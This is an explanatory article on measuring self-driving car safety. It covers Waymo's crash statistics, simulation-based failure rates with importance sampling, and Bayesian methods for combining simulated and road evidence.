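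Waymo leaves freeways out of both comparisons because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so its record can't support a claim about freeway driving. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025, for example, one of its cars entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

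Police data on human drivers omit untouched vehicles too, so the rule applies equally to both. But it could hide real harm from driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do. That harm looks small so far. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found only two in which nothing hit the Waymo. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo.

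Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS study, 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone inside. Empty cars can't be the main explanation for Waymo's results, though, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%.

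The human average also includes old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider the ordinary average a legitimate benchmark but add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

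### Old and new software

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. The result is an average over versions, many of which are no longer in use. But more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent driving carries a lot of weight.

In its June update, Waymo (2026) gave the totals through March. Subtracting these from the totals through June leaves about 28 injury crashes in the latest quarter, against 162 expected, which is again a reduction of about 83%. The number of serious crashes stayed at three while the expected number rose by eight. This count may change, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and some of these may arrive late.

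A single crash could also change a total of three considerably. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a November 2026 crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, this crash could add two to the total.

### Miles that came after release

Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, so it covers more distance in six weeks than Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would in a year. At that rate, 275 million miles take 16 months, but the 11 billion needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths would still take over 50 years. Waymo got clear results on injuries much sooner because the improvement was much larger than 20%.

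Almost none of this evidence existed when Waymo began carrying the public without a driver. In 2020, its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix. Human drivers would have averaged about 0.1 police-reported injury crashes over that distance. Even at five times the human rate, the cars would have had a 61% chance of having no such crash that year.

Waymo had also driven millions of test miles with a human at the wheel, but that person could step in before a crash, so the decision to release the cars had to rest largely on other evidence. Waymo says it judges whether a version is safe enough through a safety case, a structured argument that sets out its methods and test results, and later checks that judgement against the road record. The record since then suggests that the decision was good, at least with respect to injuries. This doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who said only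 that developers couldn't have shown this by test driving beforehand.

Later decisions are easier because Waymo can enter a new city with evidence from hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to new places, but they seem to have carried over to Atlanta, where Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 5.4 million miles. Waymo also had no serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only 1.2 on average over the same distance, so a fleet no better than them would have had a 30% chance of having none.

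### Operators with small fleets

A company starting today with a small fleet is roughly where Waymo was in 2020. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes and 0.2 serious ones in a million miles. A million driverless miles without an injury crash would be good evidence of an improvement, since a fleet no better than human drivers would manage it only 2% of the time. But a million miles without a serious crash would be very weak evidence of one, since that fleet would manage it 81% of the time.

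Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo's American competitors because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Tesla had two in July 2025 and none in the later period, which could mean that its cars drive well or that they haven't driven much.

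*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This method works for every company that files reports, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

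## How can a simulator produce a failure rate for the road?

A company about to release its first driverless cars has driven few real miles but can simulate billions. It can't add the two together, because many simulated tests deliberately put the car in danger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran such tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. When a simulated pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. The testers included more of the dangerous crossings than of the easy ones, so this figure isn't a crash rate. Converting it to crashes per mile requires knowing how often each kind of crossing happens in real traffic.

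### Adding up the scenarios

The usual method is to multiply the number of times each scenario, such as a car cutting in, occurs per mile by the chance that it ends in a crash, and then add up the results for all scenarios. This is a finer version of the weighted sum for town and motorway driving.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) credits Najm and daSilva (2000) with the idea of estimating a safety system's benefit from how often drivers get into conflicts and how well the system then avoids a crash. A simulator can estimate how likely a conflict is to end in a crash, but the frequency of conflicts has to come from real driving.

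Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash each time | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| A car cuts in closely | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| A car runs a red light across the path | 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.6 |

The rarest scenario, meeting a red-light runner, causes two thirds of the crashes. A car would have to drive 500 million miles to meet 1,000 red-light runners. A simulator can easily stage 1,000 of them, which is enough to measure the 20% crash probability to within about 2.5 percentage points.

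The simulator can't show how often people run red lights, though. If they do so six times per million miles instead of twice, the total rises from 0.6 to 1.4 crashes per million miles. A threefold error for hard braking would raise the total only to 0.8, and is much less likely, because a million miles of driving contain about 10,000 cases of it. If the company got its figure for red lights from two encounters in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency is 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles. The total could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.6, and running more simulations wouldn't narrow that range.

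The total will be too low if the list leaves out a scenario that nobody has thought of. The frequencies also vary from place to place. Scanlon and colleagues found that crossing traffic accounts for a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, than in the rest of the Phoenix area.

The frequencies also depend on the car under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that stays in other drivers' blind spots, where they are more likely to cut in on it. Cut-in frequencies from human driving would be too low for such a car, and too high for one that keeps its distance.

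### Replaying recorded drives

A company can get realistic frequencies by reusing recordings of real drives. It puts the new software in control of the recorded car and runs the scene again in simulation. Each situation then comes up as often as it did on the road, so dividing the simulated crashes by the recorded miles gives a crash rate per mile.

Recorded traffic can't react when the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording. If the software brakes earlier, for instance, the car behind will continue along its recorded path and hit it. The simulator therefore needs models of other drivers that react to the car, and the crash rate depends on those models. If the simulated drivers always braked in time, the simulation would have no rear-end collisions, which make up most of Waymo's recent crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

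Replaying the same drives doesn't make up for a short record. If a million recorded miles contain two red-light runners, a hundred replays still contain only those two. Replay is more useful for finding faults in new software, and Scanlon and colleagues mention that Waymo uses it to look for situations where its cars might fail in ways unique to them.

Some newer simulators generate the scene with a world model, a generative AI model that predicts how traffic will develop after each of the car's actions. This lets traffic react to the car, unlike in fixed replays, but *WM-Cov* (2026) warns that the generated failures can be duplicates or involve unrealistic motion. It also argues that the reasons for considering a set of fixed replays sufficient don't carry over, because the generated scenes depend on the car under test.

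These models may also learn a bias from their training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the data show what follows a dangerous situation only in cases that ended safely. A model trained on them may be unable to generate a collision, so a reckless manoeuvre can look as safe as a cautious one. This would make the crash probabilities in the sum above too low.

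### Putting the software into fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, started instead from 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and obtained records for 92. They excluded roles Waymo's car couldn't take, such as motorcyclist or lorry driver, and crashes on roads that were unmapped or had speed limits above 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes. In some of them the software could replace either driver, so there were 91 simulations.

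The method had several steps:

1. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.
2. The researchers labelled whoever made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the other party the responder.
3. They replaced one driver with Waymo's software and timed its approach so that the vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, a car that kept to the speed limit might have missed the collision simply by arriving later than the speeding driver it replaced.
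4. They ran the scene with the other vehicle taking no evasive action, repeated it five times and kept the worst result.

| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the four milder ones, someone turned left across its path. Braking cut the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7% in one of these, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

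The software avoided 32 crashes as responder, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes a case in which a speeding driver ran a red light. The simulated Waymo had a green light but slowed down until the other car had passed, because it predicted that the car wouldn't stop.

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and software that follows the rules of the road will rarely do these things. An automated car that starts a crash will probably do so for reasons that don't appear in any record of human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

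The responder result is more informative, but it also can't be turned directly into a rate, because the sample contains only situations that ended in a death. Suppose that human drivers meet 1,000 red-light runners and crash into 10 of them. A reconstruction of those 10 crashes might show that an automated car avoids 8, which looks like an 80% reduction. But if the car also crashed in 1% of the 990 encounters that the human drivers escaped, it would have about 12 crashes in total, compared with their 10. Ruling this out would require simulating the near misses too.

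So it would be a mistake to multiply the human death rate by the 18% of responder crashes that Waymo's software didn't avoid. Scanlon and colleagues don't do this, and they warn against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety. The more recent *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses crash records to guide the behaviour of simulated traffic, producing new crash scenarios that resemble real ones instead of replaying each crash as it happened.

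### Importance sampling

A simulator can also generate ordinary traffic, in which dangerous situations are as rare as on the road. One could then count crashes per simulated mile, but this again requires enormous mileage. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, by the same formula as for the death rate. At one crash per million miles, that means 30 million simulated miles for each new version of the software.

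Importance sampling reduces the mileage by making dangerous situations more common and correcting for it afterwards. Let $x$ stand for everything that the surrounding traffic does during a simulated drive, $P(x)$ for its probability in ordinary traffic and $A$ for a crash. The probability of a crash is

$$P(A) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(A\mid x) .$$

The tester now picks a more dangerous kind of traffic, in which $x$ has probability $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

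$$P(A) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,P(A\mid x) .$$

This is an average over drives in the dangerous traffic, with each crash multiplied by the weight $W(x) = P(x)/q(x)$. The tester can therefore run $n$ drives in that traffic and calculate

$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W(x_j)\,I_A(x_j) ,$$

where $I_A$ is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

In the invented example, people run red lights across the car's path twice per million miles. Suppose the simulator makes this happen once every 10 miles, which is 50,000 times as often. Each resulting crash then counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 10,000 simulated miles, the car meets about 1,000 red-light runners and hits about 200 of them. After weighting, these count as 0.004 crashes, or 0.4 per million miles, which is the correct rate for the road.

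The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a crash is possible in ordinary traffic. That doesn't guarantee a good result in any single run. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}\,P(A\mid x) - P(A)^2\right] ,$$

which becomes huge if $q(x)$ is much smaller than $P(x)$ for some situation that leads to crashes. This happens when the tester has misjudged what is dangerous.

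Suppose a car meets a lorry parked in its lane once every 100,000 miles and hits it one time in ten. That adds one crash per million miles. The tester thinks parked lorries are harmless and makes them 100 times rarer in the simulation, so each crash with one has a weight of 100. A simulation of 100,000 miles then has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a crash. Nearly every run will miss the problem. An occasional run will include one crash and give a rate of about 1,000 per million miles. The average over all runs is correct, but no single run gives a useful estimate. A typical run will also give a small margin of error, because the tester calculates it from the crashes that did occur.

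Long drives can make the estimate unreliable even if the tester has judged the dangers well. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision the simulator has altered. If the square of each ratio averages 1.1, where 1 would mean no alteration, the square of the weight averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, after 100 decisions. A few drives then carry almost all the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 100,000 such drives provide only as much information as about seven drives in ordinary traffic.

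Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, add that if the system has several distinct kinds of failure, a popular way of learning $q$ from earlier runs may concentrate on one kind and neglect the others.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided the problem of long drives by letting nearly all the simulated traffic behave normally, since most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a few seconds. At each step, their program scored every possible manoeuvre of the nearby cars by multiplying how often human drivers make it in that situation by how likely it is to cause a crash. Only the car with the highest score became more likely to do something dangerous.

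To limit the damage from bad scores, the chosen car still behaved normally with probability $\varepsilon$, which keeps the ratio for that decision from exceeding $1/\varepsilon$. The recommended value is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which caps the ratio at 2. The program altered only about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made by nearby cars.

They tested two simple computer models of automated cars on a simulated highway, in dry daylight conditions and over 400 metres at a time. In ordinary simulated traffic, the safer model crashed about once in 6 million tests. In the altered traffic, it crashed about once in 22. They then compared how many tests it took to estimate each model's crash rate to within 30%:

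| Model | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on standard driving rules | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million tests | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The estimates from the two kinds of traffic agreed, which is an important check because the scores came from a stand-in model of the car. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the program will not target it, and it will come up only as often as in ordinary traffic. The 23,200 tests cover about 5,800 miles, so they would almost certainly miss a weakness that causes one crash per million miles. Such a weakness would more than double the safer model's crash rate. Feng and colleagues could rule this out because they had also run the slow test, but the method is meant for cases in which the slow test is impractical.

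In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to decide how likely the dangerous manoeuvre should be at each moment. Because danger is rare in most traffic, they discarded the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the data, and trained only on the rest. The speed-up was about 2,100 times on a simulated two-lane highway and 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout, but only about 940 times for 25-kilometre trips. The risk of missing crashes is real, since one version of the training produced traffic that underestimated the crash rate.

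They also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and they reported a speed-up of around 100,000 times. The comparison figures, 25 million and 21 million tests, must be calculations, since nobody could drive that many tests on a track. So, unlike in simulation, there was no slow test to check the result against.

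### Recent work

Some of the same researchers have since worked on making the simulated traffic more realistic. Recorded driving contains so few crashes that a model trained on it won't crash at the right rate. Liu and colleagues therefore make each simulated driver occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle. They then repeatedly adjust how often each type of human error occurs and rerun the traffic until the mix of crash types resembles the real one.

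The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This close match is weak evidence that the simulator is right, because the method adjusts the errors to fit real crash statistics. It also gives little evidence of how people would behave around an automated car.

Liu and colleagues then ran Autoware.Universe through about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated that it crashes once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one, the car got permanently stuck in a small roundabout if another vehicle entered at the wrong moment. The developers fixed this after hearing about it.

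The experiment was an easy test of importance sampling, however, because crashes occurred once every 330 miles. At that rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would contain the 30 crashes needed to estimate the rate to within 30%. A car as good as human drivers would need 10 million miles, and the speed-up would really matter only at that scale.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, rather than an academic model, and found rare failures that ordinary simulation had missed. Finding failures is easier than estimating a rate, because engineers can fix a fault without knowing how often it would occur.

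Estimating a rate also requires the weights, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that developers rarely have the explicit probabilities that the weights require. It proposes learning them with a diffusion model, the kind of AI model behind many image generators. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses unreliable margins of error by proposing an estimator whose guarantees hold for a limited number of samples. Importance sampling is also used beyond vehicles. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate the probability of language model outputs as rare as one in a billion.

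### What the resulting rate describes

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate on average as their ordinary simulated traffic. They also say that this ordinary traffic can represent real-world safety because it comes from recorded driving, but the mathematics of importance sampling doesn't support that separate claim.

The margin of error has the same limitation. In the invented example, suppose real red-light runners drive faster than simulated ones, so the car hits two in five of them instead of one in five. The true rate is then 1.0 crashes per million miles, but the simulator will keep giving 0.6, and running it for longer only narrows the margin around that figure.

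Some of these differences are easy to identify. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by the car failing to see something. Waymo's Chandler study simulated the sensors, but only at their average performance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed the methods for reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it. An assessor therefore has to allow for the simulator gap before using a simulated rate as a prior for the real one, and more simulation won't show how large that gap is.

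## How is a simulated prior updated with field data?

An assessor with a long simulator record and a short road record can build a prior from the simulator data and update it with the road data by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simple because simulated failures and miles add directly to real ones, but it is hard to decide what fraction of a real mile each simulated mile should count as.

### Adding failures and miles

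The usual prior for a failure rate $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta\lambda} .$$

If the car then has $k$ failures in $n$ miles, the Poisson formula gives a likelihood proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-n\lambda}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$p(\lambda \mid k, n) \propto \lambda^{\alpha+k-1} e^{-(\beta+n)\lambda} ,$$

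which is another gamma distribution, with $\alpha+k$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+n$ in place of $\beta$. So $\alpha$ works like a number of failures before the trial and $\beta$ like a number of miles. The average of the distribution is $\alpha/\beta$, or failures divided by miles.

An assessor with no earlier evidence can start from a flat prior, which has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the 95% credible bound is $3/n$, the rule-of-three limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the mileage formula in ISO 21448 matches this prior exactly.

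Even the choice between two "uninformative" priors changes the bound. Some researchers prefer Jeffreys' prior, which has $\alpha = 0.5$ and puts more weight on rates near zero. It lowers the bound to $1.9/n$ and reduces the fatality-free driving needed to match the human death rate from 275 million miles to 176 million.

### How much a simulated mile counts

Suppose the simulator produced $s$ failures in $m$ miles. The assessor can reduce the weight of this evidence by raising its likelihood to a power $d$ between 0 and 1:

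$$\left(\lambda^{s} e^{-m\lambda}\right)^{d} = \lambda^{ds} e^{-dm\lambda} .$$

The simulation then counts as $ds$ failures in $dm$ miles, so each simulated mile counts as a fraction $d$ of a real mile. Statisticians call this a power prior. *ANPP* (2024) credits the idea to Ibrahim and Chen, who proposed it in 2000 for reusing historical data. At $d = 0$ the assessor ignores the old data, and at $d = 1$ they treat old and new data alike. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), which describes software for planning clinical trials with such priors, allows a separate value of $d$ for each source. A car company could use one for its simulator and another for miles driven by an older version of its software.

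Here is an invented case, with mileages similar to Waymo's in 2020. A company has simulated 10 billion miles of ordinary traffic and driven 20 million real ones, with no deaths in either. Starting from a flat prior, the 95% credible bound on the death rate is

$$\frac{3}{10\text{ billion}\times d + 20\text{ million}} .$$

| Discount factor $d$ | Equivalent real miles | Bound, deaths per mile | Deaths per 100 million miles |
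|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02 billion | $3.0\times10^{-10}$ | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 120 million | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 30 million | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ | 10 |
| 0 | 20 million | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 |

The company can claim to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles only if $d$ is at least 0.0255, which counts 39 simulated miles as about one real mile. At $d = 1$ the car looks 36 times safer than human drivers, and at $d = 0.001$ the bound is nine times the human rate. The claim therefore depends on the value of $d$, which is in neither the simulation record nor the field record.

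A large fixed $d$ also makes the real miles almost irrelevant. If the car killed someone during the field trial, the bound at $d = 1$ would rise only from 0.030 to 0.047 deaths per 100 million miles. Yet a car with a death rate that low would have less than a 1% chance of causing a death in 20 million miles. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls such a mismatch prior-data conflict. With a fixed discount, the assessor borrows just as much from the simulator however badly the field data contradict it.

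### Why a clean trial can't settle the discount

One could treat $d$ as another unknown and let the field data decide. For this, the assessor needs the chance of a clean trial at each value of $d$. With no deaths in simulation, it is

$$P(\text{no deaths}\mid d) = \frac{10\text{ billion}\times d}{10\text{ billion}\times d + 20\text{ million}} = \frac{d}{d+0.002} .$$

This is Littlewood and Strigini's formula for further failure-free hours, with discounted simulated miles in place of past hours. The chance of a failure-free trial is 33% when the discount factor $d$ is 0.001, 83% at $d = 0.01$ and 99.8% at $d = 1$. Because the chance always rises with $d$, a failure-free trial is evidence for trusting the simulator more. Choosing the best-fitting value would set $d$ to 1 after a single failure-free mile.

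But the clean trial is very weak evidence. It is only 1.2 times as likely at $d = 1$ as at $d = 0.01$, although the bounds at these values differ more than 80-fold. Even a car with 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, over twice the human rate, would have a 61% chance of driving the trial's 20 million miles without a death.

Putting a prior on $d$ leaves the problem in place, because two priors that could both seem neutral give bounds that differ twentyfold. If the assessor considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, the bound is 0.18 deaths per 100 million miles, a sixth of the human rate. This prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a 99% probability, before any driving, that a simulated mile is worth more than a hundredth of a real one. If the assessor instead gives equal probability to each tenfold range between 0.0001 and 1, the bound is 3.8, more than three times the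 human rate.

There is a related asymmetry in large samples. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that, for the common cases of normal and binomial data, as the old and new datasets both grow, the posterior for the discount factor can concentrate at 0 if the datasets conflict but never concentrates at 1, even if they agree. *ANPP* notes that any discrepancy will eventually drive the discount factor to zero, even if the old data are still useful. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) also concludes that estimating the discount from the data only partially solves the problem.

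A death would be much more informative than a clean trial. One death in the 20 million real miles would lower the best-fitting $d$ from 1 to 0.002 and raise the bound about 400-fold, to 12 deaths per 100 million miles. So an adaptive discount can correct for an optimistic simulator after people have been misled, but until then it gives the simulated data nearly full weight.

### Keeping some weight on a wrong simulator

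A mixture prior explicitly allows for the simulator being wrong. The assessor combines a prior based on the old data with a much vaguer one and gives each a weight. FDA interprets the weight on the first prior as the probability that the source of the old data applies. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues developed a well-known version for clinical trials.

In the invented case, the assessor might give 90% of the weight to the simulated record at full value and 10% to a sceptical prior with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ = 10 million miles, which averages 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The chance of a clean field trial is 99.8% if the simulator is right and 33% under the sceptical prior. By Bayes' rule, a clean trial lowers the weight of the sceptical prior from 10% to 3.6%, and a trial with one death raises it to 93%.

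The table compares how the methods react, in deaths per 100 million miles:

| Method | 95% bound after no deaths | 95% bound after one death |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount, $d = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fixed discount, $d = 0.01$ | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Best-fitting discount | 0.03 | 11.9 |
| Mixture, 10% sceptical | 0.04 | 15.5 |
| Mixture, 20% sceptical | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Real miles only | 15.0 | 23.7 |

After a death, most of the mixture's weight shifts from the simulation to the sceptical prior, as one would want. After a clean trial, the bound depends heavily on the sceptical prior's initial weight, and raising that weight from 10% to 20% multiplies the bound by more than 30. This happens because a 95% bound excludes the worst 5% of the distribution. An initial weight of 10% falls to 3.6% after the trial, so the sceptical prior fits entirely within the excluded 5%, but an initial weight of 20% falls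 only to 7.7%, so part of it must be counted.

An assessor using a mixture should therefore report more than one bound. In the 10% case, the 99% bound is 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about 100 times the 95% bound. Only the 99% bound reflects the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

### Correcting the simulator instead of discounting it

Discounting makes the estimated rate less certain but does not change it. With $d = 0.01$, for instance, 100 simulated deaths in 10 billion miles become one death in 100 million miles, which is the same rate. Discounting therefore does not correct a simulator that consistently produces half as many deaths per mile as occur on real roads.

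A discrepancy term can. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan made this approach popular for computer models in general, by describing reality as the model's output plus an unknown error that has its own prior. For failure rates, a ratio is more convenient than a sum:

$$\lambda_{\text{road}} = r \times \lambda_{\text{sim}} .$$

Suppose the simulator gives a well-measured rate of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor thinks the road rate is probably the same, but could be 10 or even 100 times as high. The field trial again covers 20 million miles.

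| Ratio $r$ | Road rate, deaths per 100 million miles | Prior | After no deaths | After one death | After three deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 69% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 29% | 56% | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 2% | 31% | 98% |

After one death, the most likely explanation is that the simulator's rate is wrong by a factor of 10, and after three, it is almost certainly wrong by a factor of 100. The assessor corrects the simulated rate instead of discarding it, so the simulation is still useful. For example, it could help compare two versions of the software if the same correction applies to both.

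A clean trial lowers the probability of a hundredfold error from 10% to 2%. But it barely distinguishes a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 10, so their probabilities depend mainly on the prior. If the assessor had left out the third row, the probability of a hundredfold error would have stayed at zero no matter how many deaths occurred in the trial.

FDA describes a similar bias parameter and suggests considering it when there is reliable evidence of the bias's size, or at least a suspicion that a bias exists. For a simulator, that evidence has to come from comparing its results with results on the road. An assessor without that evidence can also report the worst conclusion across all the priors they consider defensible.

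### Automatic braking for cyclists and pedestrians

Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019) applied the method thoroughly in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, to estimate how many deaths and serious injuries a prototype would prevent. The prototype brakes or steers by itself when a car is about to hit a cyclist or pedestrian.

Their simulations started from 1,943 real German crashes with reliable records of how each vehicle and person had moved. They sorted these into 12 types, such as a car turning right across a cyclist's path, and reran them with computer models of the new system. The main braking model avoided 1,148 of the 1,934 crashes to which it applied, or 59%. It did best when the car turned left towards an oncoming cyclist (86%) and worst when something hid a crossing pedestrian from view (22%).

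The real-world evidence came from 44 test-track runs, with robots driving the car and dummies as cyclists and pedestrians. The car avoided a collision every time.

For each type of crash and initial speed, the prior for the probability of avoiding a crash was a beta distribution, the counterpart of the gamma for trials that either succeed or fail. Its two parameters were the numbers of simulated crashes avoided and not avoided. Each track test then counted as two simulated crashes. For a car turning left at 15 kilometres per hour towards a cyclist crossing from the left, the simulated car avoided 20 crashes and failed to avoid 11. One successful track test changed these counts to 22 and 11, which raised the average probability of avoiding a crash from 65% to 67%.

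They then fitted curves to cover other speeds, estimated how fast the car would be going in the remaining collisions, and calculated the resulting injuries. The overall result hardly moved:

| Weight of one track test, in simulated crashes | Reduction in deaths | Reduction in serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulation only) | 78% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 59% |
| 2 (the study's choice) | 78% | 60% |
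| 10 | 79% | 63% |

The weight matters little in this table because 44 tests are few compared with almost 2,000 simulated crashes. The track tests could only slightly shift an estimate that was already well away from 0 and 100%, and they couldn't change the estimated collision speeds because none of them ended in a collision. The choice of discount isn't always harmless. In the mileage example, it determines nearly all the evidence for a rate close to zero.

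Counting each track test twice and halving the weight of each simulated trial both give an average of 67% in the left-turn example, but their margins of error differ. Doubling the track tests gives as much evidence as 33 trials. Halving the simulations gives as much as 16.5, so the margin of error is about 40% wider. If the track test is the standard, halving the simulations is the right method.

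The 44 successes may also conflict with the simulation. For a car turning right across the path of a cyclist going the same way, the study's fitted curve gives a 36% chance of avoiding a crash at 10 kilometres per hour and 40% at 15. The prototype passed three tests at each speed. If the six tests were independent, the chance of passing them all was only 0.3%, even though the curve already reflects the tests.

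That would suggest either that the simulator was too pessimistic or that the tests were easier than real crashes. However, the robots repeated each run almost exactly, so three runs at one speed may provide little more evidence than one. If they count as one, the chance is a reasonable 14%. A fixed weight can't handle either possibility, because it counts every run in full and doesn't change when the simulation and the tests disagree.

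Kovaceva and colleagues also mention that dummies are expensive and easy to damage, so a project team may run only the tests it expects the car to pass. Successes from such tests shouldn't count as if the tests were a random sample of real crashes.

### Deciding when to stop testing

So far the length of the field trial has been fixed, but an assessor who updates after every mile could stop as soon as the result is good enough. With a flat prior, the probability that a car is at least as safe as human drivers reaches 95% after 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million miles with one.

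Many Bayesians see nothing wrong with stopping at whichever comes first, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the plan for when to stop. But stopping this way amounts to extending a failed test, and with unlimited extensions a car with the same fatality rate as human drivers would eventually pass. A regulator who wants to limit false passes therefore has to fix the stopping rules in advance.

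In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester checks the record after each failure or stretch of driving. The tester compares how likely that record is under an acceptable failure rate and under a better one, and stops when the ratio of the two likelihoods crosses one of two preset limits. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds that the test is useful mainly because a failure needn't force the tester to start again. The test rarely shortens a run without failures. With a 1% limit on false passes, such a run could end earlier than in the fixed test only if the tester accepted a chance of about 92% or more of failing a good car.

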